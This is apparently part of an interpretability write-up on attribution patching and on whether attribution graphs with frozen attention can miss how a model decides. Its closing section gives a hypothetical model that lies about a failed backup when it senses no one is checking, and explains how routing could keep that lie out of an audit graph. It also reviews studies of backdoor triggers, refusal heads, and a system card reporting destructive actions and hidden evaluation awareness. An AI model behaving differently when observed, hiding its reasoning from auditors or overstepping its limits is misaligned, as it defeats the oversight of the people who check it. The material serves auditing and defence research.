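An obvious alternative to freezing attention is to let gradients flow through it. Attribution patching does this to estimate the result of activation patching. If a component has the value $n$ on the clean prompt and $n'$ on the other prompt, and $L$ is the output score, the estimate is

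$$(n'-n)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components with two forward passes and one backward pass. Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, and Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

Attribution patching's estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with real patching for the connections between components and found an $R^2$ of 0.27. On average, the estimates overstated a connection's importance by about a factor of two. Their quality also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.946 between the two methods across the layers of one robot-control model, GR00T N1.7. In another, π0.5, attribution patching predicted that changing a direction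 in the instruction would have the largest positive effect of all the changes tested, but the real effect was negative.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, traced many of the worst misses to attention saturation, described earlier, in which the gradient almost vanishes for a head that puts nearly all its weight on one position.

Suppose an attention head reads from two positions, and the first position's score is 8 points higher than the second's. The first position's weight is 0.9997, and the slope of that weight with respect to the score is about 0.0003. If the other prompt's query lowers the first position's score by 10 points, the weight falls to 0.12. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.003, but the actual fall is 0.88.

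This is a good reason to distrust the gradient, but not to prefer freezing, which predicts no fall. Freezing is more accurate when the gradient overshoots. If the two positions start with equal scores, each has a weight of 0.5 and the slope is 0.25. Raising one score by 10 points adds about 0.5 to its weight, but the gradient predicts an increase of 2.5, which is impossible for weights that sum to one. The gradient is off by about 2, and the frozen prediction of zero is off by about 0.5.

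The correction by Kramár and colleagues recomputes the softmax instead. To estimate the effect of patching a query, they combine the new query with the original keys, calculate the new attention weights $\alpha'$, and use the gradient only from there on:

$$(\alpha'-\alpha)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha}$$

In the saturated example, this calculates the fall of 0.88 exactly and approximates only its effect on the rest of the network. Keys need a similar calculation, and the two together take less compute than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, many of the important components that ordinary attribution patching had ranked far too low were queries and keys, and the correction fixed many of these rankings. But it applies only when the researcher patches a query or key directly. The estimate for an earlier component that changes the query still relies on the gradient through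 the softmax.

A second failure occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 point directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, so the true total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, ten times too small. To correct for this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer's gradient amounts to freezing its output, so here freezing helps to find components that a total-effect estimate misses. Their method with both corrections is called AtP\*.

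### Relevance methods with and without attention

The best evidence for freezing comes from *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from relevance propagation. Its propagation rules treat attention weights and normalization denominators as constants. The paper compares both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, in eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for the gradient and 0.956 for relevance propagation.

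Actual patching lets attention and normalization respond to the change. Yet an estimate that ignored those responses predicted the total effect far better than one that tried to include them. This can happen in a deep network when estimating the responses badly adds more error than leaving them out.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from freezing attention. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also changed how credit passes through the MLPs' activation functions and gates. Normalization is an unlikely source, because Baroni and colleagues found that removing it from GPT-2 didn't improve attribution patching. The prompts may also have favored frozen attention. Each pair swaps the two names, so, as in the patching experiments on IOI, the heads that track the repeated name's position probably change little. The gains were smaller for attention outputs than for MLP outputs and the residual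 stream.

A more direct comparison favors propagating through attention. Chen and colleagues tested AttnLRP against CP-LRP, its variant with attention detached. On 300 sentences, they set GPT-2 small's input embeddings to zero one after another, starting either with the tokens a method ranked as most relevant or with those it ranked as least relevant. A good ranking makes the probability of the predicted word fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The score is the area between the two curves:

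| Method | Treatment of attention weights | Area between curves | Sentences with a positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | Fixed, with credit also passed to queries and keys | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | Traces the size of contributions, whatever the predicted word | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | Propagates through the softmax | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP | Detached | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random ranking | None | −0.001 | 49% |

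AttnLRP's score is about a third higher than CP-LRP's. The model recomputes its attention after every deletion, so a method scores higher if it finds words that affect the output through attention.

But Information Flow Routes does almost as well as the best method, although its scores for the input tokens are the same whatever word the model is supposed to predict. So a method can apparently succeed by finding words that matter for the sentence in general. Technical choices also make a large difference. When Chen and colleagues started AttnLRP from the raw logit instead of subtracting the average logit, it succeeded on only 6% of sentences. The comparison covers one small model, so it doesn't overturn the results from larger ones.

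### What UNPACK predicts

Chen and colleagues also checked UNPACK against ablations inside the network. For each pair of components, they calculated how strongly the earlier one affects the later one's selections. If the later component is an attention head, this measure is the standard deviation, across positions, of the earlier component's contributions to the head's attention scores. A component that raises every attention score by the same amount therefore gets zero.

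In one experiment, researchers added up each component's scores over all later heads, then removed its output from what those heads read and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They did the same for MLP layers. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation within each layer between the summed score and the drop in prediction quality ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and from 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

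Unlike the tests of attribution graphs, these ablations let the attention patterns change. They are good evidence that a component's contributions to attention scores indicate how much it matters for attention. However, Chen and colleagues chose five components per layer to cover a wide range of scores, which makes the components easier to rank correctly. They also averaged the damage over ordinary text rather than measuring the effect on a particular answer. And the scores are computed before UNPACK assigns credit to paths and tokens, so the correlations don't validate the division of credit into equal thirds.

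Path credit is not always specific to the task on IOI. Chen and colleagues compared the usual prompts with controls in which no name repeats. Credit for heads in the known circuit fell sharply on the controls, as it should. Head 3.0, a duplicate token head, supplied 4.4% of the credit reaching the S-inhibition heads on IOI prompts and 0.2% on the controls. Credit for layer-0 heads changed much less, with head 0.1 supplying 10.8% on IOI prompts and 14.7% on the controls.

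Chen and colleagues think the layer-0 components act like a constant bias that contributes to every prompt. The high credit these components receive may still correctly describe where the computation got its inputs, and setting them to zero could do a lot of damage. But replacing their outputs with those from a similar prompt would change little, because the components behave similarly on both. Credit from a single run implicitly compares a component with its absence, so it doesn't show what distinguishes one prompt from another. Chen and colleagues needed control prompts to see this difference, and they had none for the task of completing a later year.

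### One intervention, four runs

A direct test of freezing would apply the same intervention to the same prompt four times, once for each combination of frozen or free attention and frozen or free normalization. All four runs should use the model's real MLP layers, so that transcoder errors aren't confused with the effects of freezing. An ordinary run without the intervention provides the baseline.

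The word "National" in the acronym prompt is a natural candidate. Suppose a researcher suppresses its features and records how far the logit for "DAG" falls. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| | Normalization frozen | Normalization free |
|---|---|---|
| **Attention frozen** | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Attention free** | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The fall of 0.2 with both frozen is the one to compare with the graph's prediction. Any gap between the two comes from the transcoder or from treating its features as linear, and a better transcoder could reduce it.

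Freeing attention alone adds 1.2 points, which is the pure indirect effect through attention with the normalization denominators held fixed. Freeing normalization alone adds 0.1 points, which is the pure indirect effect through the denominators with attention held fixed.

Freeing both the attention patterns and the denominators adds 1.0 point, the full amount that freezing left out. Freeing each one alone adds amounts that sum to 1.3 points, so the interaction between their responses is −0.3. Part of this interaction could come from the denominators' effect on the attention patterns, which appears only when both are free.

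These numbers would support the idea that "National" works mainly by directing attention. If the N after the bracket is enough for the model's prediction, all four results should be small. Kamath and colleagues compared steering with the other heads' attention frozen and with it free, and Stolfo and colleagues did the same for ablations and the final denominator. The four runs would combine both comparisons on a single intervention.

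The features tested should include some that the graph ranks low or prunes, since a feature that acts through attention is likely to be among them. Replacing activations with their values from a similar prompt would be safer than multiplying them by −5, because extreme values could disturb attention in ways that ordinary text never does. The researcher should also record probabilities, because entropy neurons can change the model's confidence without changing which token is most likely. Results for individual prompts matter as much as the average, because freeing attention will sometimes make an effect larger, when the feature steers the heads, and sometimes smaller, when other heads compensate, and these changes could average out to near zero.

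## Routing in refusal, backdoors and deception

A feature that works only by directing attention has no edge to the output in an attribution graph. This is mostly an inconvenience in the acronym and banana examples. It would matter more if a model used attention to choose between an honest answer and a dishonest one, because the graph could then account for the whole dishonest answer without showing why the model chose it.

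### How routing could hide a lie

Suppose a company asks its model whether last night's backup worked. The prompt includes a server log with the word "failed" and a draft report with the word "completed". One attention head copies the answer from one of the two. The model also has a feature, "observed", that is active when the prompt suggests that someone will check the answer. When this feature is active, the head puts 0.95 of its attention on "failed" and 0.05 on "completed". Otherwise, the weights are reversed.

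In an example with invented numbers, each word adds 6 points to its own logit when it receives full attention. When the feature is active, "failed" leads by 5.7 − 0.3 = 5.4 points and the model tells the truth. When it is inactive, "failed" trails by 5.4 points and the model lies. The feature's total effect on the lead is 10.8 points. The feature doesn't change the content at the two words, so its effect is zero when attention is frozen. In mediation analysis, all 10.8 points are pure indirect effect.

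The graph for the lie would show "completed" in the draft report raising the logit for "completed". An auditor would see a model that relied on the wrong document, and the graph of an honest mistake would look the same.

The feature stays completely out of the graph only if three conditions hold. First, both answers must already be available at positions the head can attend to. If the model had to generate the false answer, the features that did so would appear in the graph. Second, the "observed" feature must change the scores of the two words by different amounts, because raising both equally leaves the attention weights unchanged. Third, it must have no other way to affect the output. It may act through intermediate features, such as one for "use the draft report", but these must also only change attention weights. Pruning would then remove them along with the "observed" feature, since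 it keeps only nodes that influence the output.

The last condition is hard to meet. Every later head and MLP layer can read what a feature writes to the residual stream, and a model that represents that it is being observed would probably also change its tone or add caveats. Some of that content would show up in the graph. Ordinary training doesn't push a model to keep it out, although developers might do so if they penalized models based on their graphs.

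This is a good reply to the claim that the feature would be invisible, but the graph could still greatly understate the feature's effect. If the feature also added 0.2 points to "failed" directly, the graph would show an edge of 0.2 for a total effect of 11, and pruning might still remove that edge.

Two simple checks would expose this model, though both require the auditor to guess what to vary. The auditor could remove the hints of observation from the prompt, draw a second graph and see the credit move from one word to the other, or could suppress the feature and let attention respond. Suppressing the feature with attention frozen, as Ameisen and colleagues did in their validation experiments, would show nothing.

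### Detecting a topic and choosing a response

An auditor could also ignore the edges and search for active features related to observation. Finding one would be a useful warning, but models often represent something without acting on it.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared nine open-weight models, eight of them Chinese, on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Frank trained linear probes to separate 24 sensitive questions from 24 matched controls. The probes separated them perfectly in every model, but this meant very little, because probes did just as well at separating food from technology, and even groups that Frank had drawn at random. With thousands of dimensions and only 48 prompts, some direction will almost always separate the two groups.

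A harder test was to leave one subject, such as Tibet, out of the training questions. At the best layer, probes in eight models still classified questions about the omitted subject correctly 94–100% of the time on average, so these models seem to have a general representation of political sensitivity.

Yet they respond very differently. Human reviewers read Chinese-language answers from four of the models. They judged 94% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B to be propaganda and 88% of those from GLM-4-9B to be accurate, while Phi-4-mini evaded the question in 59% of its answers. GLM-Z1-9B answered all 32 English questions in detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen Square, and then refused some of them in Chinese. Another model, Yi-1.5-9B, never refused a political question in English, although probes could detect the political content there too. (Frank left Yi out of the main results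 because of problems with the data.)

Frank calls the step from detection to response "routing". This use of the term covers more than the choice of which positions an attention head reads. Frank infers routing from interventions that change the response but leave detection intact, and the step could equally take place in MLP layers or in attention.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found a similar gap in models that reason at length before they answer. At each token, their probe estimates how likely the model is to refuse. In poorly aligned models, the estimate rises while the model reasons about a harmful request, stays high, and then collapses at the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models show little or no collapse at the same point, which suggests that the collapse is not just an error by the probe, even though Yin and colleagues trained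 it on a different kind of text.

These last tokens are a fixed template that also follows the reasoning about harmless requests, so whatever makes the difference must reach them from earlier positions, which is possible only through attention. Yin and colleagues traced the collapse to a small set of heads by applying the probe to each head's output separately. When they removed these heads in poorly aligned models, the success rate of attacks fell below 10%. Both experiments used each head's whole output, so they don't show whether the heads attend to different positions after a harmful request or read different content from the same positions.

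### Refusal gates

A second study by Frank, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), looks for the heads that turn detection into refusal. It compares sensitive prompts with matched prompts that the model answers normally. In each of three models, Frank identifies one "gate" head that starts the process and several later "amplifier" heads that strengthen the signal towards refusal.

In Qwen3-8B the gate is in layer 17. It attends to the sensitive word on politically sensitive prompts and to punctuation on the matched prompts. Frank used direct logit attribution to score each head by how much it favors refusal words over the first word of the normal answer, and how much this changes between the paired prompts. The gate contributes less than 1% and ranks 292nd of 1,152 heads. It ranked between 277th and 314th under four other definitions of the score.

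Frank then swapped the gate's output between the paired prompts. The outcome measure is how unlikely the model finds a short continuation, the one it wrote itself for the control prompt. The total effect is how much more unlikely this text becomes after the sensitive prompt. Putting the control output into the sensitive run is noising (PIE + INT), and the reverse swap is denoising (PIE). The table gives both, and the interaction, as percentages of the total effect:

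| Model | PIE + INT | PIE | INT | Later heads weakened without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 0.79% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 0.06% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 7.11% | 2 of 3 |

Frank looks for gates among heads that have an effect in both swaps, and treats heads that matter mainly in the sensitive run as likely amplifiers. The table suggests that gates and amplifiers differ in degree. The gate in Phi-4-mini has nearly the same effect regardless of the state of the rest of the network, but in Gemma-2-2B about five sixths of the gate's effect comes from interaction with the rest of the network.

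For the last column, Frank set the gate's output to zero and measured the direct logit attribution of selected later heads. In Qwen3-8B, five of the six heads contributed less to refusal and the sixth contributed more. To check whether this was specific to the gate, Frank removed ten random heads from similar depths. Their removal weakened the later heads by 3.9% on average, compared with 10.5% for the gate, although the largest effect among them was 7.7%.

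Some of these changes may come from normalization. Frank's attribution freezes the final denominator within each run, but removing the gate changes the denominator between runs. In Gemma-2-2B, two of the heads Frank measured come before the gate, so removing it can't affect their outputs. Their scores still changed, one of them by about a tenth as much as the largest drop among the later heads.

The gate is a good example of what direct logit attribution can miss, but it isn't evidence that freezing attention patterns hides an effect. An attribution graph with frozen attention could still include the gate's effect through later heads that copy its output. It would miss the gate's influence only to the extent that the gate changes later heads' attention patterns.

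Frank's experiments can't settle whether it does. The removal experiment measures what the later heads write, not where they attend. The swaps replace the gate's whole output, which depends on both its QK and OV circuits. A researcher could separate the two by running the gate with its attention pattern from one prompt and its content from the other.

The gate also explains little of the refusal on its own. In Qwen3-8B, swapping its output changes the outcome by only about 1%. Frank tried the swap on only ten heads, which an earlier test had selected, so a stronger gate could exist elsewhere. MLP layers supply about 23% of the direct attribution on varied prompts and about 61% on prompts about a single topic.

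In an automated test of Phi-4-mini, removing the gate alone left all 30 refusals in place. In a test scored by people, the model refused 33 of 33 requests with the gate and 32 of 33 without it. Refusal in this model must involve much more of the network than one head. Single heads may also matter less as models grow. Frank compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four families by weakening one direction in a head's output. In every family, the strongest head had a smaller effect in the larger model.

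### Attention in backdoored models

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone plants in a model during training so that a particular trigger in the prompt produces a particular behavior. Backdoors are useful test cases for hidden decisions because researchers know both the trigger and the behavior.

The most direct test of attention is in *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The backdoored model is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that begins its answers with "Aha" when the prompt contains "Current year 2024". Lin and colleagues replaced the attention pattern of one head at a time with uniform weights:

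$$a_{ij}=\frac{1}{i}\quad\text{for } j\le i$$

with positions counted from 1. They did this by multiplying the head's queries and keys by a tiny number, which makes all the scores nearly equal. The OV circuit stays as it was, so the head still copies content but no longer selects where to read.

Flattening a single head in the layers where the backdoor was most sensitive cut the trigger's success rate by 40% on average, with a range of 39.8% to 43.2%. To defend against backdoors, Lin and colleagues plant two more triggers in the model and later train all of them away. After the planting, flattening one head cut the success rate of the new triggers by 38.2% to 60.2%. It cut the original trigger's success rate by 94% on average, and the most sensitive layer had moved from layer 18 to layer 4.

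These are very large effects for single heads. If three heads each account for 40% of the trigger's success, their effects add up to 120%, so either the heads depend on one another or flattening a head does broader damage. Lin and colleagues don't report accuracy on ordinary prompts for this test, so the model might stop outputting "Aha" only because it is damaged.

Their second experiment makes general damage a less likely explanation. It uses a model whose safety training had been poisoned, so that a trigger makes it comply with requests it would normally refuse. Flattening one head in layer 5 or layer 11 cut the trigger's success by 97% on average, compared with 19–28% in layers 4, 6 and 7. For this kind of backdoor, Lin and colleagues count any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success for the trigger, even gibberish, so the drop means that the model went back to refusing.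 They don't explain why nearly every head in a layer should be indispensable, which is still odd.

The test also compares a head's normal attention pattern with a uniform one, rather than with its pattern on the same prompt without the trigger. It therefore shows that the backdoor needs these heads to attend selectively, but not that the trigger changes where they attend. A head that always attends to the previous token would give the same result.

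Even a trigger that heads attend to might be easy to see in a frozen graph, because those heads also copy content from the trigger, and the graph would trace that content. The graph would miss the trigger only if the trigger made heads attend to other words, as the "observed" feature does in the backup example.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced a backdoor through the whole of Gaperon-8B, whose developers deliberately trained it to switch from English to French after a three-word Latin phrase. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the phrase's nine tokens into the last position of the prompt. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for only 20–25%.

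This result may differ from the 40% that Lin and colleagues found for single heads partly because the experiments ran in opposite directions. Kulumba and colleagues pasted one head's output into a run where noise had replaced the trigger. This is denoising, and it leaves out interactions between heads. Lin and colleagues damaged one head in an otherwise intact run, which includes those interactions. If the heads depend on each other, damaging one has a large effect even though restoring one has little. But the two studies also used different models and backdoors.

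With the Latin phrase intact, the last position attends mainly to the later trigger tokens, with average weights peaking at 0.10 to 0.12. When the same nine tokens are scrambled, its attention is diffuse and the model prefers French on 12% of prompts instead of 98%. The change in attention may not explain this drop, because reordering the tokens also changes what earlier layers write at those positions. Kulumba and colleagues patched whole head outputs, so they can't separate the two explanations.

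From layer 8 onwards, the signal stays in the residual stream at the last position until the final layer's MLP, which accounts for about 63% of the effect, turns it into French. Disrupting this position at any layer stops the switch, but in many of the middle and late layers, a standard probe that recognizes ordinary French text classifies the position as English. The probe does not detect the signal there, even though the signal travels as content. An attribution graph could still trace the signal if its features captured it.

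Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found that backdoors in the same family of models reuse ordinary heads. They ranked heads by how much each one's output contributes to the switch in language after a trigger, and again by how much it contributes when the preceding text really is in French or German. Their overlap scores for three sizes of model imply that three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, when chance would usually produce no overlap. An audit that looks for unusual heads might therefore miss these backdoors. The researchers again patched whole outputs.

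In backdoored models too, a feature can detect the trigger without controlling the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of two Gaperon models. Features in all three places can identify the trigger almost perfectly. Removing the attention and MLP features rarely stops the language switch, but removing residual stream features can. In the best case, at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, this lowered the rate of switching to French by 79 percentage points. The attention features describe what heads write, so the experiments don't test whether attention patterns matter.

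Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, planted three kinds of backdoor in Llama 2 and compared different heads' attention patterns over the prompt while the model generated its answer. Triggers made these patterns more alike, raising the 99th percentile of cosine similarity among all pairs of heads from 0.89–0.93 to 0.97–0.995.

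Jin and colleagues suggest that the heads converge on the trigger because it is the simplest clue to the required answer. But the model also writes different text after a trigger, and the patterns they measured start from that text, so the similarity could result from the new behavior instead of causing it.

### Audits of frontier models

Developers have begun to use attribution graphs when assessing their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes them as practical tools for investigating the model's behavior. Anthropic also used sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. One case study concerns the model misrepresenting tool results.

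In the same assessment, Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated and repeated several tests, including tests of deception and sycophancy. This kind of experiment suits the problem of the "observed" feature better than a graph does. If the model generates text normally while a researcher suppresses the feature, attention can change in response, so the experiment measures the total effect. It doesn't show which path carried the effect, but it can reveal an effect that a graph computed with attention frozen would miss.

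Anthropic reports in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to further a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicate that the model represents these actions as transgressive while taking them. Anthropic also found that the model shows significant rates of evaluation awareness, which it doesn't always verbalize. As with the censored topics that Frank studied, finding that a model represents something doesn't show how that representation affects its behavior.

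*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) traces the first half of the path, from the prompt to the signal that the model recognizes a test. It uses integrated gradients, which add up an output's gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, to find the tokens that produce this signal. In smaller models such as Phi-3-Mini, 5% of the tokens, mainly multiple-choice markers and sterile formatting, account for about 70% of the signal. In the larger Phi-3-Medium, 5% of the tokens account for about 45%. An auditor could use results like these to choose which cues to vary. Hidden routing would occur in the second half of the path, from the signal to the answer.

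Work on attacks against image models comes closer to explaining harmful routing. In a typographic attack, misleading text inside an image changes what a model recognizes there. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) traces this through attention scores. For a chosen concept, it credits each patch $j$ of the image with

$$A_j\,(V_j-F)$$

where $A_j$ is the attention weight on the patch, $V_j$ is how much of the concept the head would copy from there, and $F$ is how much it copies in total. This is the routing term from the analysis of frozen attention, applied to one direction in the head's output. Like that term, it almost vanishes when the head already puts nearly all its attention on one patch.

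None of these studies shows a case where a frozen explanation missed the cause of a deceptive answer and another method found it. The clearest examples of the gap involve harmless behavior, such as the heads that pick the right option in a multiple-choice question. The lack of a deceptive example is weak evidence that deceptive routing is rare, because the refusal and backdoor studies didn't test whether a frozen-attention graph would have missed the mechanism.

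Researchers could make such a comparison by training a small model to copy one of two values from its prompt, depending on a harmless cue. They could check whether the cue has an edge in the graph for the answer, then suppress the cue's features twice, once with attention frozen and once with it free. If the cue works through attention, Kamath and colleagues' method should show that its features contribute to the attention scores of the heads that copy the value. The cue might also have strong ordinary edges, even though the task requires only a change of attention. That would support the view that features rarely affect attention without also having ordinary edges.
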